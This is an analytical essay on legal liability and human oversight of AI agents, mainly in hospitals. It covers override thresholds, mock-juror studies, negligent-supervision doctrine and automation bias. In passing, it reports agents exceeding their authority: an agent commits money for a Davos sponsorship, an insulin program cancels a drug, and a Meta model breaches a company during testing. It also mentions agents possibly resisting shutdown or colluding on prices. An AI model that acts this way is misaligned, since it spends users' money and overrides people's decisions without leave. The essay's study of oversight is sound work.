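The Hand formula leaves no such room, but it requires numerical estimates. Suppose there is a 10% chance that 1,200 mg is wrong for her and 900 mg is right, and that overriding has no drawback besides the risk of undertreatment. If an overdose is 20 times as harmful as undertreating her cancer, the threshold for overriding is about a 5% chance of error, so the oncologist should override. If it is only three times as harmful, the threshold is 25%, and the oncologist should leave the dose at 1,200 mg.

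### Departure as an error detector

A deviation standard is useful only if departures are often errors. In an invented example, an AI system takes 10,000 actions and 2% of them are wrong. Of the wrong actions, 60% depart from accepted practice, as do 5% of the right ones.

| | Departs from practice | Conforms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Right | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 610 | 9,390 | 10,000 |

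The rule flags 610 actions, of which 120 (20%) are wrong, and it misses 80 errors. A flagged action is therefore about ten times as likely to be wrong as the average action, but 490 of the flags are false alarms. If the customary alternative is right whenever the AI system is wrong, overriding every flagged action is worthwhile only when a missed override does more than about four times as much harm as a needless one (490 divided by 120). Some needless overrides would do no harm, because two doses can both be acceptable.

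Checking actions flagged for departing from professional practice is often better than overriding them. Suppose a missed override and a needless one each do one unit of harm, while a check does a tenth of a unit and always finds the right answer. Leaving all 610 flagged actions alone would then do 120 units of harm, overriding them all would do 490, and checking them all would do 61. Departure can therefore be a good enough reason to check an action even where it doesn't justify an override.

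A stricter test flags fewer actions, but a larger share of them are wrong. Suppose 15% of the wrong actions and 0.1% of the right ones are extreme departures of the Youngberg kind. A test for such departures flags about 40 actions, 30 of them wrong, so overriding them is worthwhile even if a missed override does only half as much harm as a needless one. But it misses 170 of the 200 errors. A hospital could combine the two tests, blocking extreme departures automatically and sending the other 570 flagged actions to a human.

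The rule gets worse at detecting errors as the AI system gets better. Suppose the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, while wrong actions and right actions each depart from practice at the same rates as before. The rule now flags about 528 actions, of which only 30 (6%) are wrong. If the system improved by finding better treatments than the customary ones, it will also depart from practice more often. If 10% of its right actions do so, the rule flags 1,025 actions, of which 3% are wrong.

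Overriding every departure would then be worthwhile only if a missed override did at least 33 times as much harm as a needless one. A needless override also does more harm than before, because the supervisor now replaces a better treatment with a worse one. Even checking each flag is worthwhile only if a missed override does at least 3.4 times as much harm as a needless one. The problem eases only when the profession adopts the better treatments and they stop counting as departures.

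### What Microsoft's results put at stake

AI systems may already outperform ordinary practice in some kinds of diagnosis. In 2025 Microsoft tested its system MAI-DxO on 304 interactive cases drawn from the New England Journal of Medicine. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that it solved up to 85% of them. A panel of 21 generalist physicians solved about 20%, but they worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

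As with the diagnostic system MIRA, a physician who overrode this system at every disagreement would make the results worse. In 100 such cases, the system makes only 15 errors, so the physician could correct at most 15. Even a physician who corrected all of them would replace 80 correct diagnoses with wrong ones, more than five for each error corrected.

The test probably overstates the gap, since doctors can normally look things up and ask colleagues. One generalist's opinion is also not the same as accepted practice, and many of these patients would see a specialist in real life. But if a large part of the gap remains under ordinary conditions, a hospital that treats ordinary medical opinion as correct could lose much of such a system's benefit.

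### Why use accepted practice at all

Supervisors can look up accepted practice. The oncologist can find the accepted dose of 900 mg in seconds but cannot look up the probability that 1,200 mg is wrong for this patient. Guidelines also reflect some of the weighing that the Hand formula requires, since under Bolitho a professional view counts only if its supporters have weighed the risks and benefits. In that sense, a deviation standard lets the supervisor rely on weighing that the profession has already done.

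Courts know how to apply this test, because expert witnesses can testify about what competent doctors do. In Germany, where courts appoint the experts, the experts' opinion is often decisive. A supervisor who overrides a dose because no competent oncologist would give it can therefore predict fairly well how an expert will assess the override.

It also seems reasonable, on grounds of legitimacy, to require justification when a new system departs from practices that patients and doctors already accept. Peters gives two traditional reasons for deferring to medical custom: lay juries should not condemn what most doctors do, and doctors can be trusted to put patients first. Choi adds that a professional standard suits services that are essential, dangerous and impossible to govern by a uniform rule. An AI company cannot claim the same trust simply because its product does a doctor's work. Choi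 doubts that even the people who build AI models should get a professional standard yet, and for now favours strict liability, which would make them pay for harm even if they had been careful.

### Where accepted practice misleads

The test of departure from professional practice was made for judging conduct afterwards. In *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) describe how experts compare a doctor's conduct with medical norms once harm has occurred. These experts have the full record and plenty of time, whereas a supervisor may have two minutes and one screen. Giorgetti and colleagues warn that a clinic could assign doctors to review AI output, raise their caseloads because reviewing is quicker, and leave them as "liability sponges" who take the blame for errors they had no real chance to catch.

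Even experts may not know what accepted practice is. Peters notes that they often cannot say what fraction of doctors would have acted as the defendant did, and that one physician-lawyer thought it would take a national survey to find out. Practice varies widely between communities, and studies have found that nearly half of physicians do not follow clinical guidelines. Two supervisors who trained in different places could therefore disagree about whether the same 1,200 mg dose departs from accepted practice.

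Some errors look normal. If the AI system orders 900 mg for a patient whose kidneys began to fail yesterday, the dose matches the guideline, and a supervisor who hasn't seen the new blood test has no reason to stop it. In the invented example, 80 of the 200 errors are of this kind. An AI system that learned from doctors' records may be especially prone to them, because it can copy mistakes that are common enough to count as normal practice.

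Custom can also lag behind the evidence. Peters writes that oncologists were so sure of radical mastectomy that they blocked clinical trials of it for decades, disfiguring thousands of women with a worthless operation. Fifteen years after a major study showed the benefits of strict glucose control, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of annual tests. If an AI system followed the evidence in such a period, a supervisor who overrode it for departing from custom would be harming patients.

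The law can also settle on a new technology too early. Froomkin and colleagues give the example of electronic fetal monitoring. Researchers in early studies expected it to halve both deaths during labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those predictions, but malpractice verdicts based on the monitors continued. If following the AI system became accepted practice on similarly weak evidence, the deviation standard would discourage supervisors from correcting the system's errors.

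### A duty to follow the better system

A supervisor may also face liability for overriding a system more accurate than they are. In 2019 Froomkin and colleagues predicted that American malpractice law would come to require AI diagnosis once it was demonstrably superior, meaning that it made significantly fewer errors of one kind, such as missed cancers, and no more of the other kind. Doctors could rarely cite cost or lack of equipment as a defense, because software can run remotely and serve many clinics. In states that still judge doctors by customary practice, they would face legal pressure to use the system later, once most specialists used it.

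Froomkin and colleagues write that a doctor who overrode such a system would be taking "a terrible malpractice risk". The two-schools defence would not help doctors who were merely unwilling to modernise. They make one exception, for clearly ludicrous output, where the doctor has a duty to step in and relying on the output could be gross negligence. Their position is therefore close to the Youngberg test, because the supervisor would override only what no reasonable doctor could believe.

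They think this would be bad. If doctors stopped diagnosing, new training data would come mostly from the machines' decisions, and fewer people would have the skill to notice when those decisions were wrong. They would therefore change the law to require meaningful participation by a human doctor, even though paying for both the doctor and the machine would be expensive.

Berz, writing about English law, rejects the step from accuracy to duty. A system that beats the average doctor may not beat this doctor on this patient, and good averages can hide poor results for patients whom the training data underrepresents. Berz would recognise a duty to follow AI advice only under these conditions:

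- The use is lawful and within the system's approved scope.
- A body such as NICE has endorsed the system, or its use has become ordinary competent practice.
- The doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why the system made this recommendation.

When these conditions hold, a doctor who departs from the advice must give a reason. Showing that the patient falls outside the group the system was designed for would be enough, but general unease would not. Following the advice can also be negligent, for example if the highlighted region of a scan doesn't fit the diagnosis and the doctor orders no further test.

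Berz gives the better account of the law as it stands, since doctors have no general duty to follow AI. But the argument from averages is weaker than it looks. Doctors rely on averages whenever they prescribe a drug based on trial results, and a supervisor with no particular information about the patient has little else to rely on. Requiring an explanation also has a drawback. Giorgetti and colleagues point out that explanations of opaque models are approximations that can mislead, and that doctors don't always use them well. An accurate system with no explanation may serve a patient better than a less accurate one with a persuasive explanation.

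The two positions grow closer over time. If NICE endorsed the dosing system and the system showed on screen that the patient's tumour was growing quickly, Berz would also expect the oncologist to justify cutting the 1,200 mg dose. The positions would still differ on a very accurate system that nobody can interpret. Berz writes about tools that advise, so applying the argument to an autonomous system means extending a duty to follow its advice into a duty not to override it.

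Berz argues that courts may draw unfavourable conclusions when a hospital fails to keep information it had a duty to preserve. Under either view, a supervisor who overrides a dose should therefore record what the system showed and why they disagreed.

Medical societies could settle part of this question in advance. Ueda, Ochiai and colleagues (2026), in *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*, write from Japan, where a 2018 government notice treats AI as a tool and leaves final responsibility with the physician. They warn that a physician who overrides a superior system could face significant liability if the patient is harmed. They ask professional societies to lead in writing guidelines on when human intervention is justified.

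### How mock jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

Experiments give some idea of how juries might respond. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested a prediction by legal scholars that doctors would increase their liability by accepting nonstandard AI advice. Each participant read one of four versions of a case about a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI tool recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or a nonstandard 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

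For *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants, including physicians from four academic hospitals. The table gives the average ratings, where a higher number means a more reasonable decision.

| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 (1,356) | US adults, 2023 (1,202) | German physicians (248) | German adults (1,358) |
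|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.8 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Accepted nonstandard advice | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |

All four groups rated rejecting standard advice lowest. But they did not rate a doctor who rejected a fivefold dose and gave the standard one meaningfully higher than a doctor who accepted it, and the 2020 sample rated the rejecting doctor slightly lower. These participants would therefore have given little protection to a doctor who followed the customary-practice rule and overruled the AI tool because its dose was unusual.

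The patient was always harmed, so accepting the advice corresponds to a missed override and rejecting it corresponds to a needless one. In both US samples, participants rated the needless override of standard advice as clearly less reasonable than the missed one. If real juries think the same way, a supervisor who fears a lawsuit has a reason not to override the AI system. The gap fell from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023, so the effect may be weakening.

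Real trials also include expert witnesses, but no expert told these participants how far outside accepted practice 4,500 mg was. The results from German physicians are relevant because such doctors can serve as court-appointed experts. The physicians were more lenient overall but just as willing to excuse a doctor who accepted unusual advice.

Mock jurors are also more likely to side against a radiologist who misses something that AI catches. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein's team in which a radiologist overlooked a brain bleed. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 73% of participants sided with the patient if an AI tool had detected the bleed, compared with 50% if the tool had also missed it.

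Information about the tool's errors changed these verdicts. When participants learned that half of the tool's positive findings were false alarms, the share siding with the patient fell from 73% to 49%, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. When the tool had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its all-clear results were wrong cut the share from 50% to 34%. The effects were smaller in a second case, about lung cancer. A hospital that measures how often its AI system is wrong when its output conflicts with a supervisor's judgment would therefore have useful evidence in court and a better basis for its override rule.

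How the radiologist reads the scan matters too. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up experiment with 282 participants, again used a brain bleed that the AI tool had flagged and the radiologist had missed. Participants sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice instead of once (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so participants were apparently giving credit for the extra care.

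## What employment and supervision law adds

Courts usually apply professional standards to the person who did the work. But employers, senior doctors and nurses must sometimes act on other people's mistakes, and cases about them are a better guide to when a supervisor has to step in. The table lists four rules that could apply to AI systems.

| Rule | Trigger | Knowledge required | Expected response |
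|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent supervision | Signs that an employee is unfit for the job | The employer knew, or would have known with reasonable care | Retrain, restrict or remove the employee |
| Scope of employment | The employee departs from the assigned work | None | None; the rule decides who pays afterwards |
| Attending physician's duty | A trainee asks for help or faces a case beyond their ability | What the physician knew or should have found out | Advise, attend or take over |
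| Nurse's duty | An order looks dangerous or unclear, or a doctor ignores a deteriorating patient | What a competent nurse would recognise | Hold the order, question it, then go to someone more senior |

### Negligent supervision

An employer usually pays for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Negligent supervision is a separate claim that the employer itself was careless. Under the North Carolina Pattern Jury Instructions' *Employment Relationship* (2023), the injured person must prove that:

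1. the employee committed a negligent or wrongful act;
2. the employer owed the injured person a duty of care;
3. the employee was incompetent, meaning unfit for the work;
4. the employer knew this before the act, or should have known;
5. the incompetence was a foreseeable cause of the injury.

Because of the words "should have known", an employer can't escape the duty by not looking. Jurors may treat earlier careless acts as evidence that the employee was incompetent, but not as evidence that the employee was careless on this occasion.

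For an AI agent, this is mainly a rule about suspension, because it is triggered by a pattern and affects the agent's whole job. A supervisor deciding whether to override a single action shouldn't adopt the limit on using past errors. That limit protects people from being judged on their reputation, but an AI agent with a worse record is more likely to get its next action wrong.

When hospitals use copies of the same model, their combined error record can also affect what each hospital should have known. Suppose 20 hospitals run the same program and accept one serious error in 1,000 cases. Each finds one such error in its first 300 cases. This is weak evidence of a problem at any single hospital, because an acceptable program would produce at least one error in 300 cases about 26% of the time. But the hospitals have 20 errors in 6,000 cases between them, when the accepted rate would produce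 about six. The chance of an acceptable program producing at least 20 is less than one in 100,000. If the hospitals could easily have shared their figures, a court might reasonably decide that all of them should have known.

CACI's *Negligent Hiring, Supervision, or Retention of Employee*, a model instruction for California juries, sets a narrower condition. The employer must have had reason to know of the risk of the particular harm that followed. A hospital that knows its insulin program handles kidney disease badly may therefore have no notice that the program also misreads a new glucose sensor.

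### When an employee departs from the assigned work

In Joel v Morison (1834), an English judge said that an employer is liable for harm a driver causes on a detour made while on the employer's business, but not for harm he causes while on "a frolic of his own".

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, applies this distinction to AI agents by examining their logs instead of their intentions. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He couldn't pay that, but he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao would have courts check four things about the harmful step:

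- whether the log contains a goal set by a human;
- whether a chain of subgoals or actions connects that goal to the step;
- whether the step was within the agent's permissions;
- whether it was high-risk, for example irreversible or legally binding, and went ahead without confirmation.

The sponsorship was connected to the man's goal, so Yao treats it as an unauthorised means. Liability would probably fall on the company that let the agent commit money without a spending cap. If the sponsorship had been unconnected to his goal, the agent would have been on a frolic, so the user would owe nothing and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

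A hospital could use the same checks as an override rule while the agent is working. Suppose the insulin program, told to keep a man's blood sugar in range, cancels his prednisone because the drug raises blood sugar. The supervisor should block this even if stopping prednisone might help him, because changing other drugs is not the program's job. Applying the rule takes no estimate of error rates and little medical judgement, and software could do most of it. But the rule does not help with the three dose increases that worried the nurse, because setting doses is the program's job, even though a mistake in doing so could be fatal.

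The line is also unclear in serious cases. Scarcella and Merken (2026) report in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that a Meta AI model breached a company during cybersecurity testing. If a model breaks into an outside company to complete its assigned test, the break-in might count under Yao's rule as an unauthorised means to that goal rather than a frolic, though any supervisor should stop it.

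Releasing the user from liability for a frolic could also give the user less reason to watch for one. Liability for negligent supervision partly fills this gap. According to the North Carolina instructions, the claim becomes important when an employee may have acted outside the scope of employment. The American restatement of tort law has a similar rule. As Penn State's *Negligent Hiring, Training and Supervision (Retention)* summarises it, the employer must have known, or had reason to know, that the employee needed controlling. The restatement also requires that the employer be able to control the employee.

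Another exception covers employees who use their position to do harm. An opinion from the South Dakota Unified Judicial System gives the example of a telegraph operator who sends a false telegram asking for money and keeps what arrives. The employer may be liable because the job made the fraud possible. A hospital that gives an AI agent its email account and passwords creates a similar risk.

### The attending physician and the trainee

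In Mozingo v. Pitt County Memorial Hospital (1992), the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for patients whom trainees might be treating, was on call at home while trainees ran a maternity ward. A trainee phoned him when a baby's shoulder became stuck during delivery. He left at once, but the baby was born before he arrived and was injured. The family argued that he should have called the ward to ask about its cases. The North Carolina Supreme Court held that he owed the patient reasonable care in supervising the trainees, and left a jury to decide whether waiting at home for a call was enough.

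The English case Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority (1986) concerned the trainee's side. A junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, which made the oxygen readings misleading. The junior asked a senior doctor to check. The senior doctor missed the mistake and then repeated it with a replacement catheter. The Court of Appeal found the senior doctor negligent but not the junior, who had met the required standard by asking for help. (The House of Lords later ordered a new trial on whether the extra oxygen had caused the baby's blindness.)

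Accreditation rules for American teaching hospitals require each programme to list the circumstances in which a trainee must contact a supervisor, so the decision isn't left entirely to the trainee. Trainees also gain independence in stages. A hospital could write a similar list for an AI agent, and Utah's three phases of prescription review already resemble staged training.

The analogy has two weaknesses. A trainee often knows when a case is too hard, whereas many AI systems are overconfident, so a supervisor who waits for the agent to escalate will miss more hard cases. The physician's duty to ask about the ward is therefore the better model for AI, which means checking cases the agent has not flagged. Trainees also keep what they have learned, but an update can change an agent's behaviour overnight, so the independence it was granted for past performance may no longer be justified.

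### The nurse and the dangerous order

In Norton v. Argonaut Insurance Company (1962), a doctor in Louisiana ordered 3 cc of a heart drug for a baby, meaning the oral liquid but not saying so. The nurse didn't know the drug came in that form and injected it. The injectable version was about five times as strong, and the baby died. The nurse had asked other doctors on the ward about the order, but not the one who wrote it. The court held both the nurse and the prescribing doctor negligent. Uncertainty about what the order meant was enough to require the nurse to call the doctor who wrote it, whether or not the nurse knew it was wrong.

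In Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital (1965), an 18-year-old lost part of a leg after a plaster cast cut off his circulation. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a jury could hold the hospital liable because skilled nurses would have recognised the danger and, if the doctor failed to act, told the hospital's management.

This is the closest match for the nurse watching the insulin program. A reasonable doubt triggers the response, which begins with a question because asking does less harm than replacing the dose. Three increases in eight days and a message about eating less seem enough to raise a reasonable doubt.

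However, a human must answer for a doubtful order from an AI agent. The agent can't independently check its own order, so the hospital would have to name a doctor whom the nurse can reach before the next dose. The nurse also needs time to refuse the order. A nurse injecting by hand has that time, but a pump that takes its orders directly from an AI system delivers the dose without a pause for review.

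Nurses don't always challenge orders when they should. In a 1966 experiment by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling, 21 of 22 nurses were ready to give twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug after a phone call from an unknown doctor. When researchers ran a similar experiment in 1977 with a familiar drug and let nurses talk to colleagues, 16 of 18 didn't comply. A hospital that wants nurses to question an AI agent should therefore teach them what its normal orders look like and make it easy to consult someone. A white paper from the University of York and its partners, which Today Headline summarised in March 2025, recommends that clinicians not defer to AI tools as they would to senior colleagues.

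### How an AI agent differs from an employee

Employers control their staff mainly through incentives, monitoring and sanctions. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds that all three work poorly on AI agents:

- **Incentives:** Bonuses address a lack of motivation, but an AI agent's failures are often a matter of competence. An agent that cared about its own money would also have a conflict of interest with its user, which is the problem agency law exists to solve.
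- **Monitoring:** Agents can work faster than people can follow, and at a larger scale. Kolt mentions AI monitors as a promising alternative but warns that they have similar weaknesses.
- **Sanctions:** Fines, prison and a bad reputation may mean nothing to an agent. Shutting it down still works unless the agent resists, but may be expensive when people depend on it.

Shared errors are probably a bigger problem for a supervisor than the lack of motives. Suppose 50 nurses each manage insulin for 20 patients, and the laboratory changes the unit it uses to report one result. A nurse who misreads the new unit endangers 20 patients, and a colleague may notice. If 50 copies of one model do the work, all 1,000 patients may get a wrong dose within seconds. Correcting the doses at two minutes each would take a supervisor more than 33 hours. The only useful response is to stop every copy, so the hospital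 has to give someone the authority to do that after the first few errors.

Kolt warns that a failure in one agent could spread quickly to others that rely on it, and that agents working for competing shops might learn to collude on prices.

The comparison favours AI in some respects. An agent can log every action, which gives the supervisor a fuller record than most employees leave. Retraining a nurse corrects only that nurse's work, whereas a corrected model can replace every copy of the old one. Utah also has a rough equivalent of a professional licence, since the state can end the agreement under which it waives its prescribing rules.

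An AI agent's lack of human intentions may matter least. In a discussion by the law firm Jones Walker, the legal scholars Gervais and Nay point out that courts infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. A supervisor deciding whether to stop a dose needs to know what the agent is doing and what will happen next. The agent's motive is useful only if it helps predict that.

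### A duty that doesn't require an employee

A hospital's duty to supervise can cover an AI agent even if the agent is not an employee, because the duty concerns the hospital's own conduct. *Negligent Hiring, Retention or Supervision* (AZ Common Law Causes of Action, 2011) quotes an American rule that makes anyone who carries on an activity through agents liable if they are careless in using "improper persons or instrumentalities" for risky work, or in supervising the activity. An AI agent could count as an instrumentality, as an infusion pump does.

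Several scholars think existing law can handle AI. Lior (2024) argues in *Holding AI Accountable* that AI has not displaced doctrines such as employers' liability for their employees. Herbosch (2025) finds in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI mostly fits traditional liability law. Mihailis Diamantis, the legal scholar whose work is the subject of Brady's *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, would go further and treat some corporate AI much like an employee.

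The reply is persuasive on whether a duty exists, but it needs one adjustment. Negligent supervision normally requires a negligent or wrongful act by an employee, and it is unclear whether software can be negligent. A court could instead ask whether the action would have been negligent if a competent professional had taken it. It is harder to say what reasonable supervision means when the work takes seconds, because the old cases assume that an attentive employer can foresee trouble and respond to it.

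Under California's AB 316, companies and people who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves merely by saying that it acted autonomously. The law doesn't specify how to divide responsibility among the developer, the hospital and the nurse.

### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

In practice, blame often falls on the nearest human. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, though, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

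One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the critical water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. Newspapers blamed human error, but the plant's managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters, and the poor display made the operators' mistake much more likely.

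The operators' decision to shut off the pumps was a needless override. A duty to intervene would not have helped them, because they were already intervening based on wrong information.

Rules can assign blame before anything goes wrong. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even though an autopilot does much of the flying. Elish writes that regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can fail. Office employers may be starting to assign responsibility this way too. Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.

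Doctors have a similar worry. The York white paper warns that clinicians could become "liability sinks" who bear all the legal responsibility for a decision even when a faulty AI tool was a major cause. It proposes that tools supply information, not recommendations, until product-liability law changes. Clinicians in the research, which covered six tools, also preferred this arrangement. But the arrangement gives up much of the benefit of an accurate tool, and it can't apply to an autonomous system, because the system's output is an action.

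Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and the pattern has exceptions. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and its manufacturer got the blame. The machine had indicated to its operators that it had not delivered a dose, and the publicity followed months of investigation. Mock jurors have also tended to excuse doctors who followed AI advice. Operators sometimes deserve part of the blame too, so a court has to examine what each one could see and do.

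### The prosecution of the Uber safety driver

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to classify her correctly. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Police said she had been streaming a television show.

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Another prosecutor's office charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Billeaud and Snow (2023) report in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* that she pleaded guilty to endangerment and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* says the felony could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation, and questions whether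 anyone in her position could be expected to respond instantly.

Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone because her job was to watch the road and she chose to stream a show, even if long hours beside a reliable machine make that tempting. But federal investigators found that Uber had overseen its drivers poorly and done too little about their tendency to relax. By the logic of negligent supervision, Uber should have known that drivers would get bored, and it had the power to redesign the job.

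### Making the deployer responsible

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin proposes putting more of the duty on the deployer. A hospital or company would be negligent if it assigned a human to oversee an AI system without designing the job around what people can do. The deployer would have to show the overseer when the system is handling unfamiliar cases, add deliberate pauses to high-stakes decisions, and train staff on how the system fails as well as how it works.

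Htin uses the Learned Hand formula to explain why. If a tool detects tumours that doctors can't see, the burden of checking its output is almost unlimited, so it makes no sense to call a doctor careless for not checking. But the deployer can redesign the job at a finite cost, which the formula can weigh against the risk.

Under Htin's proposal, a chemical plant that relied on an operator alone would be negligent if its reactor heated up faster than an operator could respond. This would be true even if the operator had dozed off, because an alert operator would have failed too.

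Under Htin's proposal, courts would also presume that a developer was negligent if its system caused unexplained harm, unless the developer had followed a recognised risk-management standard. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, goes some way towards this by letting courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. Htin would also require deployers to report major failures and near misses to a central database, which would supply the shared record that the 20 hospitals lacked.

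This is a better allocation than blaming the nurse, but it has several problems:

- Following a design standard doesn't prove that the supervisor can catch errors. If paperwork counts as evidence of reasonable care, a hospital could have excellent documents and a useless override.
- A deployer might respond by removing the human. The duty should therefore apply to running a dangerous system without workable control, whether or not anyone has the title of supervisor.
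- Supervisors with no personal liability may take less care. Courts could keep it for people who ignore a warning they had the time and power to act on.
- Victims still have to prove carelessness or rely on a presumption. If a hospital did everything reasonable and the AI system still harmed someone, that person might get nothing.

Strict liability would solve the last problem, and Choi favours it for AI developers. Htin objects that it would discourage innovation, burden open-source projects and work better for products that stay the same than for ones that keep changing. These concerns are reasonable for developers but weaker for a hospital, which chooses where to use the system and can insure against the harm.

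Negligence law also offers limited redress for purely financial or emotional harm, such as that from the Davos sponsorship. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would extend that redress to cases where a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

### How large a penalty could be

A client could also use a contract to make a provider pay for failed oversight. Suppose a clinic buys scan readings from a company that promises a capable radiologist oversees its AI system. The clinic can't see whether the radiologist still has the skill to correct the system. The company could make its promise credible by agreeing to pay a penalty if a reading is wrong. Bauer (2026) uses a model to examine how large a penalty courts would enforce. The model covers contracts between businesses, not fines on individual supervisors.

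The penalty has to exceed the clinic's loss because some failures are never proved. If v is the value of the contract and θ the chance of proving a failure, the penalty must be at least v/θ to make the clinic whole on average. Bauer writes

θ = θ₀(1 − s)

where θ₀ is the chance of proof when the provider and the checker use unrelated models, and s measures how far they share a model's errors. With θ₀ at 85% and s at 40%, θ is 51% and the penalty must be about 1.96 times the value of the contract. More sharing requires a larger penalty.

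English courts can enforce a penalty above the actual loss if it is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that courts would recognise an interest in keeping human skill available only where penalties distinguish good providers from bad ones. Whether they do depends on how large a penalty people expect courts to enforce, so the expectation can be self-fulfilling. In Bauer's English example, expectations above 1.77 times the loss rise towards four times the loss, and expectations below it fall back to the loss. A penalty equal to the loss can't show that the radiologist is real. According to Bauer, penalties in the United States always stay at that level because courts there tie such payments to the loss.

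Providers must also be able to pay. Some insurers began excluding generative AI from coverage in January 2026. In the model, if a provider's resources fell from five times the contract's value to 1.5 times, expectations would drop below 1.77 in the third period and then keep falling even if insurance returned. A shock lasting only one period would do no permanent damage.

The model rests on a legal assumption that no court has tested, and Bauer knows of no judgment recognising this interest. The numbers are calibrated rather than estimated from data on oversight contracts. A computer has checked part of the mathematics, but that check doesn't support the assumptions about judges. Companies could avoid the penalty rules by writing the payment as a price adjustment, so the harm from strict courts is at most the cost of drafting such a contract.

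A penalty for bad outcomes may also give a company little reason to keep a human supervisor. Suppose an AI system misreads 1% of scans and a skilled radiologist would catch 80% of those errors. With a penalty of four times the contract's value and a 51% chance of proof, the radiologist saves the company about 1.6% of that value in expected penalties. If the system made a tenth as many errors, the saving would fall to 0.16%, and the company might prefer to drop the radiologist and pay the occasional penalty. A hospital that wants a working override would do better to require it in the contract, with regular tests of whether the radiologist can still catch the system's errors.

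## Automation bias and the missed override

A duty to override an AI system achieves nothing if the supervisor looks at a wrong action and accepts it, or never looks at all. Psychologists first studied these failures in aviation, where pilots had handed much of their work to autopilots and warning systems, and called the tendency automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article about hiring software, quotes an early definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a shortcut, or "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

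In *Automation bias*, a research review focused on healthcare, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) noted that computer support usually improved clinicians' performance overall, but that people often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce.

### Errors of commission and omission

A person makes an error of commission by following wrong output, and an error of omission by overlooking a problem that the system failed to report. Doctors have made errors of omission when using software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. According to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, a significant number of doctors in one study took the absence of a mark on an ambiguous mammogram as reassurance that they need not call the patient back.

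The nurse watching the insulin program makes an error of commission if they see the third dose increase and assume the program is right. It is an error of omission if the nurse never opens the patient's record because the program hasn't escalated the case. The second error is a particular danger where a hospital relies on the system to flag its own doubtful cases. An overconfident model, like GPT-6 Sol on the medical exam questions, may escalate only a minority of its errors, and a supervisor who assumes that the other cases are fine will miss the rest.

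These definitions come from advisory systems, where a person who follows wrong output has to act, for example by signing an order. With an autonomous system, both errors look the same from outside, because the supervisor does nothing and the action takes effect. A hospital investigating a missed override should therefore check whether the nurse opened the record. A nurse who opened it saw the signal and misjudged it. Otherwise, the nurse never saw the signal, and better medical judgement would not have helped.

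### Attention over a long watch

Attention also fades when there is no automation to trust. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in their shifts. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and respond whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed roughly 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than 25% in the second.

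This decline depends on time spent watching, whereas automation bias can affect a supervisor on the first case of the day. A break should help with the decline but won't make the supervisor more sceptical of the AI system.

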